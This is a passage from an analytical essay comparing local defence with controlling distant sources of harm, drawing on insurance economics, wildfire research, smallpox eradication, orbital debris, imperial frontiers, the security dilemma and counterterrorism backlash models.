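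Only part of this applies to a laboratory freezer. Researchers need to open the freezer, unlike a waste repository, and no rock on Earth is cold enough to keep it at −80 °C without power. They also can't grow new blood samples from old ones. To preserve something for centuries, a laboratory could extract the DNA, dry it and store sealed portions at room temperature in several countries. This would use far less electricity, but the laboratory would lose everything in the blood except the DNA.

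## Where acting on distant causes stops paying

A protector that can act on a distant source may still do better to spend the money at the target instead, where it could buy more safety. When local absorption and source control both work, the choice between them depends mostly on cost. The protector wants to minimise the sum of its defence spending and the losses it still expects afterwards (the *residual risk*).

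### Rarer or smaller

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the basic choice in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). *Self-protection* is spending that makes a loss less likely, such as buying a burglar alarm. *Self-insurance* is spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens, such as buying a fire extinguisher. *Market insurance*, an ordinary insurance policy, pays the owner after a loss but doesn't change its likelihood or size.

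Local absorption and source control can each make harm either rarer or smaller. At the target, a lock makes theft rarer, and a second freezer makes a loss smaller. At the source, policing makes theft rarer, and a factory next door that agrees to store less solvent makes a possible explosion smaller.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of money and a 10% chance of losing 50 of them. For 2 units it can halve either the chance of the loss or its size. Either choice raises the average outcome from 95 to 95.5. The worst outcome is 73 if the laboratory halves the size, but 48 if it halves the chance, which is less than the 50 it would have had left without spending anything. A cautious owner therefore has an extra reason to make losses smaller rather than less likely. Ehrlich and Becker noted that a person's attitude to risk affects the incentive for self-protection (reducing the chance of a loss)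 much less than it affects the incentive to insure.

They also showed that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so when insurance becomes more expensive, people do more to limit the damage themselves. But market insurance and self-protection can be complements. If an insurer charges less to customers with good locks, buying insurance gives people another reason to fit them.

Both results involve market insurance. Without insurance, making harm rarer usually reduces the benefit of making it smaller, and vice versa, because the expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. In the example, halving the size reduces the expected loss by 2.5 units, but by only 1.25 if the laboratory has already halved the chance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same distinctions to what countries do for their security.

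### Dividing the money

The same competition decides how much to spend at the target and how much at the source. Let *V* be the expected yearly loss without any defence, *A* the yearly spending on local defence and *S* the yearly spending on the source. In this illustrative model, the total cost is

*A* + *S* + *V* / [(1 + *A*/*a*)(1 + *S*/*s*)].

The constant *a* is the local spending that halves the undefended loss, and *s* is the source spending that halves the remaining loss. In this example, *V* = 1,000 and *a* = 5, in thousands of dollars a year.

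With local defence alone, each further dollar reduces the expected loss by (*V*/*a*)/(1 + *A*/*a*)² dollars. The protector should stop when that falls to one dollar, which happens when 1 + *A*/*a* is √(*V*/*a*), or about 14.1. The protector then spends about 65.7 locally, leaving a residual risk of about 70.7, for a total of about 136.4.

Now let source control become available at *s* = 25, five times the price of local defence. The first dollar at the source removes 1/25 of the residual risk, which is worth 70.7/25, or about $2.83, so it pays easily. At the best mix, one more dollar saves exactly one dollar in either place. If *R* is the residual risk, this means that

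*a* + *A* = *s* + *S* = *R*, and therefore *R*³ = *V* × *a* × *s*.

Here *R*³ is 125,000, so *R* is 50, *A* is 45 and *S* is 25. The total falls to 120. Source control alone would have cost 291, more than twice as much as local defence alone.

| Price of source control, *s* | Local spending | Source spending | Residual risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 77.7 |
| 25 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 120 |
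| 60 | 61.9 | 6.9 | 66.9 | 135.8 |
| 100 | 65.7 | 0 | 70.7 | 136.4 |

The stopping rule comes from that first dollar. After the best local defence the residual risk is √(*Va*), and the first dollar at the source saves √(*Va*)/*s*. Source spending is therefore worthwhile only if

*s* < √(*Va*) ≈ 70.7.

Returns diminish both at the source and locally, so a protector who doesn't gain from the first dollar spent at the source won't gain from spending more there. Source control can still be worth some spending when it costs twelve times as much as local defence, as in the third row, because the cheap local measures are already in place by then. But the gain is only about 0.6 on a total of 136.

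The square root is specific to this formula, but the comparison with residual risk applies more widely, as long as 1/*s* is the share of the risk that the first dollar at the source removes. With some local defences, each added unit cuts the remaining loss by the same share, as extra hours of battery do when long power cuts are very rare. If the loss falls as *V*e^(−*A*/*a*), the best local spending is only 26.5 and leaves a residual risk of 5. A source measure with *s* = 25, which was well worth its cost under the earlier formula, would then return 20 cents on its first dollar.

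Shocks too large for local defence have the opposite effect. Suppose a tenth of the undefended loss comes from fires that would destroy the whole building whatever the laboratory does inside it. The residual risk after the best local spending is then about 167, and source control with *s* = 100 becomes worth buying.

### A ceiling on spending

In 2002, Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* proposed a spending limit that does not require knowing the exact price of protection. In their model, a firm chooses how much to spend on protecting a set of information. They assumed that information with no vulnerability stays that way, that each further dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring that chance as close to zero as the firm likes. For two broad families of formulas, they found that the firm should never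 spend more than 1/e, or about 36.8%, of its expected loss.

They left open whether the limit holds for every formula that meets their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't, by constructing an example in which the best level of spending reaches 50%. Loosening the conditions slightly allows even higher shares.

The mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov later showed that the limit does hold if no dollar removes a larger *share* of the remaining loss than the dollar before it. Let *z* be the best amount to spend and *f* the expected loss that remains. The last dollar removes one dollar of loss, which is a share of 1/*f*, so every earlier dollar removed at least that share. The original loss *V* must then have been at least *f* × e^(*z*/*f*). If *x* is *z*/*f*, then *z* is at most *x*e^(−*x*) times *V*, and *x*e^(−*x*) is never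 larger than 1/e.

In the two-way model, the protector spends 45 and 25, which together are only 7% of the undefended loss. The ceiling on spending does not hold for lumpy measures. If a sea wall costs 60 and reduces an expected loss of 100 to zero, and a lower wall achieves nothing, the owner should spend 60% of the expected loss. Eradicating a disease is also lumpy, because the savings arrive only when the last case is gone.

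Even where the ceiling holds, a firm need not spend up to it. The ceiling is also based only on the firm's own losses, so preventing a breach that mostly harms customers may justify more spending than the firm would choose for itself.

### Houses in a wildfire

A wildfire may start many kilometres from the houses it destroys. In *What is the Wildland Fire Threat to Homes* (2000), the US Forest Service scientist Jack Cohen argued that whether a house burns depends mainly on conditions within a few tens of metres of it. He based this on a heat model, experiments and records of past fires.

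In the model, a wooden wall 40 metres from a large flame front would need more than ten minutes to ignite. Flames in a burning forest canopy last only about a minute in any one place. If they are cautiously assumed to last 90 seconds, the safe distance is 30 metres. In five experimental burns with flames about 20 metres high, researchers placed wooden walls 10, 20 and 30 metres from the forest edge. The wall at 10 metres ignited in the two burns where flames touched it and only scorched in the other three. The walls at 20 and 30 metres never ignited.

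Burning embers can ignite houses far from a wildfire. In California's Panorama Fire of 1980, they started the first house fires when the wildfire was still about a kilometre away. But an ember has to land on something that burns, such as a wooden roof or dry leaves in a gutter. In two Californian fires that each destroyed more than 470 homes, 95% and 86% of the houses with nonflammable roofs and at least 10 metres of cleared vegetation survived. Cohen concluded that thinning distant forest may not save a highly flammable house, whereas a house that resists ignition can survive an intense fire. *A More Effective Approach for Preventing Wildland-Urban Fire Disasters* (Cohen, 2023) again describes the disasters as a problem of structures igniting, not of controlling wildfires.

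The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 were a test of this idea in crowded suburbs. They killed 30 people, destroyed more than 16,000 homes and businesses and caused losses of $76 billion to $131 billion, according to Cal Poly, a California university. Its researchers examined 15,082 structures and 52,893 tree canopies and found that building density was the strongest predictor of loss in both of the main fires, and that trees mattered little (*Building density, not trees, drove home loss from Los Angeles firestorms*, Paso Robles Daily News, 2026).

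A neighbour's house is therefore a source of ignition, and often the most dangerous one. A fire-resistant roof protects the owner's house (local absorption) and makes it less likely to ignite the houses next door (source control). Cohen anticipated this in 2000, when he wrote that dense neighbourhoods might have to act as a community.

The measured benefits of hardening are substantial but far from complete:

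- The Spokesman-Review describes a study of more than 47,000 homes in five earlier Californian fires. Clearing vegetation within five feet and hardening the house, for example with nonflammable siding and fine mesh over vents, doubled expected survival from 20% to 40%.
- Researchers from IBHS, an American insurance industry institute, inspected more than 250 properties after the Los Angeles fires. They found that where owners cannot change the spacing between houses, only a full set of measures prevents block-by-block destruction. Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Los Angeles fires 12 months on* gives figures of 54% for structures with four resilient components and 36% for those with one or two, apparently the share that escaped damage.
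- Insurance Journal's *Study* (2026) reports a model of the burned areas in which rebuilding every home to the institute's basic standard cuts average yearly losses by 31%. The stricter standard cuts them by 35%.

The institute's inspectors visited only areas where some homes had survived, so their figures may not apply to the worst-hit streets. According to the UC ANR Fire Network (2026), people also contributed greatly to the survival of houses through small actions such as pulling away a fence panel or moving a burning doormat.

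If hardening raises survival from 20% to 40%, six houses in ten still burn, and this remaining risk can justify some source control. Suppose a town has 10,000 hardened houses worth $500,000 each, and a severe fire reaches it once a century. If each fire destroys 60% of the houses, the expected loss is $30 million a year. Preventing a tenth of these fires, perhaps by maintaining power lines better, would be worth up to $3 million a year to the town but only $300 a year to each owner, which is one reason owners rarely arrange it themselves.

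### Ending smallpox

Smallpox is the clearest case where source control was worthwhile. Before eradication, a rich country could keep the disease out by vaccinating its own people, but it had to keep paying for vaccination as long as the virus circulated anywhere. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and routine vaccination became unnecessary.

Barrett's *Eradication versus control* puts the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year, against roughly $100 million of international funding over about ten years. At a 3% discount rate, the yearly benefits are worth about $45 billion in total, or 450 times the international funding. That ratio leaves out spending by the affected countries, which the Center for Global Development puts at $200 million, on top of $98 million from donors. Including it would reduce the ratio to about 150. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*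 gives a ratio of 90. Even at that ratio, the campaign would have been worth attempting with little more than a 1% chance of success.

The United States had eliminated smallpox at home long before the overseas campaign but still gained much from eradication. Barrett estimates that the country saved about $150 million a year in vaccination costs, and that it would have earned 50 times its outlay even if it had paid all the international funding alone. *Infectious Diseases* (1998), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put American spending on the campaign at about $130 million in 1997 dollars. By then the country had saved almost $17 billion, a real return of about 46% a year.

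The Center for Global Development says the United States recovers its whole contribution every 26 days. Using GAO's figures, it would take about 78 days, which is still an excellent return. That estimate compares the $130 million contribution with the roughly $610 million that domestic smallpox control cost in 1968, both in 1997 dollars.

The two-way model would have left out much of this gain because it treats source control as a gradual reduction, in which a dollar spent at the source can save only part of the residual risk of 70.7. A measure that ends the threat also saves the 65.7 that the protector spends on local defence, so it is worth up to 136.4 a year. If it works permanently, a single payment of about 4,500 would be justified at a 3% discount rate. A protector can therefore be right to pay for ending the threat even when no small reduction at the source is worth buying.

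Barrett makes a similar point about vaccination. If each infected person would infect *R*₀ others in a population with no immunity, a country eliminates the disease by immunising at least 1 − 1/*R*₀ of its population. For polio, where *R*₀ is about 6, that is 83%. A world that vaccinated 80% of people would pay nearly the full cost of eradication every year and could never stop vaccinating. When eradication is feasible, the best policy is therefore either eradication or fairly low control, never very high control short of that.

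Eradicating a disease is not always feasible. GAO explains that smallpox was unusually vulnerable because every infection produced visible symptoms, the virus had no animal host, and one dose of a cheap, heat-tolerant vaccine was enough. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so health workers can't easily find them, and the oral vaccine needs refrigeration and up to four doses. Officials hoped to eradicate polio by 2000 and then by about 2005, but the virus was still circulating after both dates. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had also failed.

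The review *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication* also warns, in general terms, that these programmes cost much more than routine control at first and carry a high risk of failure. A campaign that stops just short of its goal may leave its backers with both the cost of source control and the continuing cost of local defence.

### Debris in orbit

Satellites need both local defence and action on distant causes, because local defence works against the smallest and largest pieces of debris but not against those in between. In low Earth orbit, dead satellites, rocket stages and fragments can hit a working satellite at several kilometres a second.

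*Cost and Benefit Analysis of Mitigating, Tracking, and Remediating Orbital Debris* (Locke, Colvin and colleagues, 2024) compared the possible responses for NASA. The earlier NASA study, *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Orbital Debris Remediation* (Colvin, Karcz and Wusk, 2023), considered only ways of dealing with existing debris.

| Size of debris | Local defence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 mm | The satellite's ordinary structure | Few assumed in the analysis |
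| 1 to 3 mm | Added shielding | Experts disagree about how dangerous these pieces are |
| 3 mm to 1 cm | Heavier shielding | Cost rises steeply with size |
| 1 to 10 cm | Almost none | About 600,000 pieces, too large to stop and too small to track routinely |
| Over 10 cm | Tracking and manoeuvres | False alarms, and satellites that cannot manoeuvre |

Shielding satellites against debris of up to 3 mm could return anywhere from nothing to 1,000 times its cost over 30 years. The range is wide because estimates of the number of pieces 1 mm or larger run from 30 million to 1.8 billion, and one of the three risk models excludes pieces under 5 mm as not dangerous enough. The highest estimate of the return also assumes that satellites start without added shielding, so operators who already have some would gain less. More than 90% of the benefit comes from shielding the most exposed tenth of satellites.

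Locke and colleagues found that tracking debris between 1 and 10 cm would leave satellite operators worse off overall, even if the tracking were free, unless it were much more accurate than today's tracking of large debris. The many warnings and unnecessary manoeuvres would cost more than the collisions the tracking prevented.

Controlling orbital debris at its source does better. The long-standing US guideline is for satellites in low orbit to come down within 25 years of the end of their missions. Shortening the limit to 15 years would return 20 to 750 times the cost. Bringing satellites down as soon as their missions end would produce nearly $9 billion in net benefits over 30 years on the favourable estimates. Nudging large objects away from predicted collisions might return up to 300 times its cost. The return from removing 50 large objects is less certain, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times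 the cost.

Locke and colleagues do not discount future benefits, and nobody has validated their models against outcomes, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Their ranking of faster disposal above removing old wreckage is more persuasive, because a working satellite can steer itself down, whereas someone has to catch a dead one. Locke and colleagues also expect more shielding to reduce the value of preventing and removing debris, which is consistent with the two-way model.

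Protectors have recently used several of these options. In November 2025 the crew of China's Shenzhou-20 mission found cracks in a window of their capsule, which Chinese officials attributed to a suspected debris strike, and came home in another crew's capsule. The astronauts who stayed behind had no sound capsule until an uncrewed replacement arrived 11 days later. At the start of 2026 SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 km to about 480 km during the year. This moves the targets to a less cluttered altitude. It is also source control, because a satellite that fails at the lower altitude falls into the atmosphere much sooner.

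### Who pays

Source control often protects people who haven't paid for it. Economists call such a benefit a *public good* because one person's enjoyment of it does not reduce anyone else's, and it is hard to exclude people who refuse to contribute.

Suppose 100 owners each face the local problem from the two-way model, and all are exposed to one source with *s* = 1,000. The first dollar spent at the source returns about $7 to the group but only about 7 cents to any single owner, so no owner acts alone. The best plan for the group is to spend about 2,684 on the source, or 26.8 each, and to cut each owner's local spending from 65.7 to 31.8. This lowers each owner's total cost from 136.4 to about 95.5. But an owner who refuses to pay while the others continue has a total cost of only about 69, so every owner has a reason not to contribute.

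The NASA figures show the same incentive. Adding enough propellant to bring a medium-sized satellite down immediately costs $85,000 to $425,000. The benefit over 30 years is $800,000 to $26 million, spread across every operator in the world. A company with 1% of the value at risk would receive only $8,000 to $260,000. By contrast, less than 1% of a shield's benefit comes from preventing further debris, and almost all the rest goes to the satellite's owner. Without a binding rule, operators will tend to buy shields and neglect disposal, even where disposal saves more in total.

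A single large beneficiary can solve the problem by paying for everyone. The United States could have done so for smallpox, and a company that owned most of the satellites in a crowded orbit would also get most of the benefit from keeping it clean. Yet even the smallpox campaign struggled for money. Barrett reports that its initial budget passed by only two votes and that cash contributions from all donors totaled less than $200,000 a year in its first seven years.

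Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it. In some cases, each country will do so as long as it expects the others to. In other cases, the last country would lose by eliminating the disease, even though the world would gain. This is more likely once its neighbours have succeeded, because fewer infections arrive from abroad and vaccination brings less local benefit. The World Health Organization cannot punish a country for stopping, so other countries have to pay that country to continue. Rich countries paid about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from poorer ones.

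Barrett finds that in ordinary disease control, when one country does more, others tend to do less. A protector who funds control at the source may therefore get less of it than the budget would otherwise buy, because other beneficiaries cut back.

### Resilience and its limits

All these calculations depend on the protector knowing which sources matter and roughly what each would cost to control. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that people usually know this. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted *anticipation*, predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*, coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them.

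Wildavsky argued that most predicted dangers never happen, and that money spent on preventing them is unavailable for those that do. General resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity are useful whatever goes wrong. He also thought that people learn to make things safer largely by trying them and correcting mistakes, so a society that forbids every risky trial gives up safety as well as progress. He accepted acting in advance against dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent.

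Suppose a laboratory can list 20 dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening this year and each causing a loss of 100. Preventing any one of them costs 8 but saves only 5 on average, so none is worth preventing. A general reserve of spare freezers, cash and trained staff costs 30 and halves any loss. The expected loss from all 20 dangers is 100, so the reserve saves 50 on average. It would also help with dangers that nobody had thought of.

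This supports local absorption in many cases, but anticipating a threat is different from controlling its source. Building a sea wall and moving a generator to a higher floor are both local measures that people have to take in advance.

Resilience doesn't help when a loss can't be reversed. In the example, suppose one of the 20 dangers would destroy the only samples from an extinct species, which the laboratory values at 10,000. The reserve cannot restore them, while preventing that danger still costs 8 and now avoids an average loss of 500. Learning from mistakes also requires survivors, so it is a poor policy for threats that could destroy a whole society.

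Irreversible loss raises *V*, which raises the highest price worth paying for source control. If *V* in the two-way model rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the threshold for *s* rises from about 71 to about 707. (A protector that ignored cost would have no threshold.) Before spending that much on a distant source, the protector should check whether the loss has to be irreversible. Duplicates kept elsewhere, like ICARDA's seeds in Svalbard, can make a loss recoverable for far less money.

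## Whether controlling sources creates new threats

The cost comparison between local defence and source control used a fixed list of threats, so it left out any new threats that controlling a source might create. A protector who takes control of a distant source may acquire something new to defend, anger people who were previously indifferent, or build a tool that others can misuse. If controlling each source made it necessary to control another, the protector would never be able to stop.

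### A buffer for the buffer

A *buffer zone* is an area around the region that slows or absorbs threats before they arrive. Once secured, the buffer has its own boundary, with sources of disturbance beyond it. The reasoning that justified the first buffer seems to justify another around it.

This regress shows that there is always something further out to secure, but securing it is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a buffer prevents losses of 20 a year, and outside disturbances cancel a tenth of this benefit. A second buffer that completely shields the first is then worth 2 a year, and a third, on the same assumptions, is worth 0.2. If each buffer costs 5 a year, the protector should stop after the first.

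Let *r* be the size of each new need for protection divided by the size of the one before it. If *r* is below 1, the total need is 1/(1 − *r*) times the first, or ten times the first when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The ratio rises if people come to value the buffer for its own sake, because it then needs protection much as the original region did. It also rises if taking the buffer creates new enemies.

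### British frontiers in the nineteenth century

In *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), the historian John S. Galbraith examined why the British Empire kept growing in India, Malaya and southern Africa even when many people in London did not want it to. Parliament had declared as early as 1784 that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. For much of the nineteenth century, businessmen who thought that colonies should pay their own way had increasing influence over British policy, and some reformers called the empire an expensive relic.

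Galbraith's explanation was that governors had wide powers and letters to London took weeks or months. When raids or civil wars beyond the border disturbed a colony, its governor often annexed the troubled area or took charge of its politics. The colony then had a new border, with new troubles on the other side.

In 1835, after a war with the Xhosa people, the governor of the Cape Colony, Benjamin D'Urban, annexed land up to the Kei River. The colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, made him give it up. Another war began in 1846, and the next year a new governor, Harry Smith, annexed the land again. Early in 1848 Smith also annexed territory beyond the Orange River, but Britain gave that territory up in 1854. The British government could therefore reverse an expansion, although its first retreat lasted only about eleven years.

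Officials sent to control a distant source of trouble can become targets themselves. In 1874, Britain began sending officials called residents to states near its ports in Malaya to advise local rulers and restore order. In November 1875, opponents in the state of Perak killed the resident, J. W. W. Birch, and Britain sent troops.

Governors may also have used disorder as an excuse to expand. Settlers wanted land, and merchants wanted tin. According to Galbraith, one man had to give up his interest in mining concessions when he took the post of resident in Malaya. The politician Richard Cobden blamed a war in Burma on a naval officer who, he said, had ignored instructions. To the extent that such motives drove expansion, it would have happened even along a quiet frontier, so the regress explains less of it.

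*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) finds the same pattern in imperial strategy. It quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new area that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that those gateways were "getting further and further away from India". Ruling India had made Russia a neighbour and given Britain a reason to keep rivals away from South Africa and, later, Egypt, which lay on the sea routes there.

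Jervis adds that when a great power withdraws from a position, others may see this as weakness and challenge the power elsewhere. So even a useless buffer can be risky to give up, which raises *r*. But Jervis observes that expansion tends to stop or slow when a border reaches natural obstacles, such as mountains or large rivers, because a small force can hold a line there.

### Rome

Complaints about expanding frontiers are much older than the British Empire. In the 190s AD the Roman emperor Septimius Severus annexed northern Mesopotamia and described it as a bulwark for Syria. The senator and historian Cassius Dio thought it had brought constant wars and great expense. He wrote that Rome had taken in peoples who bordered the Parthian empire and now had to fight their battles.

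The strategist Edward Luttwak offered the best-known modern account in *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976). He described three systems:

- Early emperors let client kingdoms deal with small threats and kept the legions free to move against large ones.
- From the late first century, Rome absorbed most of the client kingdoms and stationed its army along a fortified perimeter. This kept out raiders but left few reserves.
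- After the crises of the third century, Roman forces fought invaders inside the provinces, using fortified towns and mobile armies.

On this reading, Rome was able to stop expanding. Hadrian gave up Trajan's conquests in Mesopotamia in 117 and began his wall in Britain about five years later. Under the later system, Rome accepted more damage at home and so no longer had to seek a secure outer line.

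Many historians reject this account. Benjamin Isaac argued in 1990 that little evidence shows Roman governments planned their frontiers as a system, and that much of the army in the east was there to control people inside the empire. C. R. Whittaker saw the frontiers as broad zones of trade and contact. Susan Mattern stressed the emperors' poor geographical knowledge and their concern with honour and revenge. Others, including Everett Wheeler, replied that rulers can act strategically without leaving a written plan.

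If the critics are right that emperors conquered for glory and that nobody chose the frontier as a line of defence, Rome is weak evidence for either side. The conquests would not have been responses to threats created by earlier conquests, and the frontier would not show how to end such a regress.

### When one side's safety threatens another

States face a *security dilemma* when measures that protect one of them make others less safe. Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except criminals. Britain needed a navy to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

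How severe the dilemma is depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis judges this partly by the cost ratio, which here means the amount a state must spend to offset each dollar of a rival's attacking forces. Suppose a rival spends an extra $100 and the state can restore its safety by spending $50. If the rival then needs only $25 to respond, and so on, the two sides together spend an extra $200 and the race dies out. If each side needs $120 to offset $100, the race has no natural end. This is the same regress as before, with *r* at 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

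The other condition is whether people can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortifications and fixed guns are mainly useful to a defender. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours did, which made it harder for them to supply an invasion, but also made it harder for Russia to supply one. Jervis combines the two conditions into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
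|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Arms races, and pressure to strike first | A milder dilemma, as in most of history |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning, but aggression may still succeed | States can be safe without threatening each other |

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions also matter. Before the First World War, most European leaders thought that attack had a large advantage, so they had strong reasons to strike first. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to the defender instead. In 1922 the United States and Japan tried to improve the conditions by treaty. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its home waters but would have had difficulty attacking the other's.

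Absorbing a threat locally usually meets Jervis's conditions better than controlling its source does. Thicker insulation around a freezer can't be used to hurt anyone. But a protector must be able to reach a source to control it, and anyone who can reach a power station or a foreign port to make it safe can usually also damage it.

Defending only the local target can threaten others too. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected that once forts on Germany's western border could keep the French army out, countries in central Europe would have to rethink their policies. The forts would leave Germany freer to threaten its other neighbours. Under nuclear deterrence, where two countries are safe only because each could destroy the other in reply, a shield over one country's cities threatens the other.

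A state may also try to control distant threats at their source because its local defences are weak. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of unrest in Europe because it was an island with stable politics. Austria bordered strong powers and feared that foreign revolutions would spread. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed that great powers had a duty to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states. Jervis attributes much of this difference in policy to how vulnerable each country was.

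### Measures that recruit attackers

Police and armies can reduce the number of terrorists by capturing a group's members, destroying its camps and cutting off its money. Economists call these measures *proactive*, as opposed to defensive measures at the target. Proactive measures may also cause *backlash*, in which people who resent the measures join or support the group.

Rosendorff and Sandler (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, included this effect in a two-player game. The government first chooses how much proactive effort to make, and the terrorists then choose between a normal attack and a "spectacular", a very large attack. Proactive effort weakens the group but also increases grievances, which brings in recruits. A government that sees great harm in terrorism and can easily add proactive measures will tend to act aggressively, which can lead to a spectacular. Sandler and Siqueira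 (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, summarise the result as a dilemma, because both very weak and very harsh responses encourage spectaculars.

Harsh measures can backfire. Suppose, for example, that removing *n* members of a group in a year provokes *n*²/100 people to join.

| Members removed | New recruits | Change in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | −16 |
| 50 | 25 | −25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
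| 120 | 144 | +24 |

The best policy here is to remove 50 members. A government that counted only captures would think removing 100 was twice as good, even though the group would not shrink at all.

There is some evidence of backlash, but it is limited. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya, partly from British airbases, in response to an attack on a Berlin discotheque. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorist attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months, then returned to their earlier average within about a year. The raid therefore brought no lasting rise or fall in attacks. Other researchers found a similar pattern after Israeli raids on Palestinian groups.

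Retaliation can come from people who had not been attacking before. Siqueira and Sandler (2007), in *Terrorist backlash, terrorism mitigation, and policy delegation*, modelled two countries that face a common enemy, group A. A second group, B, objects to the measures against A and tends to attack whichever country acts more harshly. If the countries' efforts are θ₁ and θ₂, the chance that B chooses country 1 is

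½ [1 + (θ₁ − θ₂)/ψ],

where ψ reflects how uncertain the countries are about B's existing grudges. For example, if ψ is 10 and the efforts are 6 and 2, country 1 has a 70% chance of being the one that B attacks. By cutting its effort to 2, it could reduce this to 50%.

In Siqueira and Sandler's model, voters respond by electing leaders who will do less, hoping that the other country will fight group A and draw the retaliation, so the countries together do too little. In Rosendorff and Sandler's model, the government may instead do too much, especially if the spectacular attacks happen in other countries with weaker defences, because it does not suffer the damage. Whether governments do too little or too much therefore depends as much on who suffers the retaliation as on how strong it is.

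Some ways of acting on the source cause less resentment. *Suicide Terrorism and the Backlash Effect* (Rosendorff and Sandler, 2010) presents a later model with potential supporters as a third player. In that model, better economic opportunities can reduce terrorism overall, although suicide attacks may make up a larger share of what remains. Local defence can divert an attack to a neighbour, but it seldom gives anyone a new reason to attack.

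### Fires and asteroids

Controlling a source can make a threat worse even when no adversary is responding. Owners can harden their houses against fire, but governments also try to put out wildfires long before they reach any houses. Crews succeed mostly with fires that start in mild weather, so the fires that escape disproportionately burn in hot, dry and windy conditions.

Mark Kreider and colleagues named this the *suppression bias* in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. They used a simulation to separate its effects from those of climate change and the build-up of unburnt fuel. In the simulation, trying to suppress every fire made the remaining fires more severe on average. Over a human lifetime, the bias had larger effects than fuel build-up or climate change alone.

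Threats can become more severe on average without doing more total damage. Suppose a forest has 95 mild fires a year that burn 1 square kilometre each and 5 severe ones that burn 20 each. If crews put out 90 of the mild fires, the share of fires that are severe rises from 5% to 50%, but there are still five severe fires, and the total area burned falls from 195 square kilometres to 105.

Mild fires clear dead wood and undergrowth, so suppressing them creates a new threat by leaving more fuel for severe fires. In this example, once the average severe fire grows beyond 38 square kilometres, suppression has increased the total area burned. The damage may exceed its old level before that point, because severe fires kill trees that mild ones spare. Kreider and colleagues recommend letting more fires burn when conditions are mild and it is safe.

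Asteroids raise a different problem, which is that someone could misuse the ability to deflect them. On 26 September 2022, in a test called DART, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth, but the test showed that people can change an asteroid's path.

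The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it. They thought that misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts, which are very rare. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. Even a perfect defence against such impacts would do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause one were higher than one in 500,000 a year.

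Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the danger is small, mainly because aiming an asteroid is much harder than deflecting one, which only requires making it miss. If an attacker could make an asteroid pass closer to the Earth than the Moon does, but could not steer it any more precisely, the Earth would fill only about one part in 3,600 of the disc the asteroid might pass through, though its gravity would make the target somewhat larger.

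An asteroid would also be a poor weapon because it is visible, can be used only once, and could destroy the attacker's own country. One moving at about 390,000 km an hour, among the fastest known, would still take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, and another country might deflect it again in that time. Anyone capable of the attack could obtain nuclear or biological weapons more cheaply. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, another version of the essay, considers a group that hijacks a deflection test. The group would have the same trouble aiming the asteroid, because a system built to push it off course may not be able to guide it to a target.

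This reply is persuasive for the near future, though it is hard to be confident that any risk is below one in 500,000 a year. Founders Pledge accepts that the danger could grow if people settle other parts of the Solar System. These settlers might routinely move asteroids for mining, and an impact on the Earth would not damage their homes. A sky survey carries much less of this risk than a deflection system, because a telescope can't move an asteroid.

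### A cap on a sphere

Geometry offers one way in which expansion could end. Suppose a protector controls everything within some distance of a point on a perfectly smooth Earth. The controlled area is a circular cap. If θ is the angle at the Earth's centre between the middle of the cap and its edge, and *R* is the Earth's radius, then

border = 2π*R* sin θ and area = 2π*R*²(1 − cos θ).

The area grows until θ = 180°, but the border is longest at 90°, when the cap covers half the surface. Beyond 90° the border shrinks, and it disappears when the protector controls everything. If *p* is the share of the surface under control, the border is about 40,000 km × 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) long.

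The example also uses two invented rates of harmful incidents. Outsiders cause 100 a year when the border is at its longest, and proportionally fewer when it is shorter. Insiders would cause 100 a year across the whole Earth, and proportionally fewer across a smaller area.

| Share controlled | Border | From outside | From inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 km | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 10% | 24,000 km | 60 | 10 | 70 |
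| 50% | 40,000 km | 100 | 50 | 150 |
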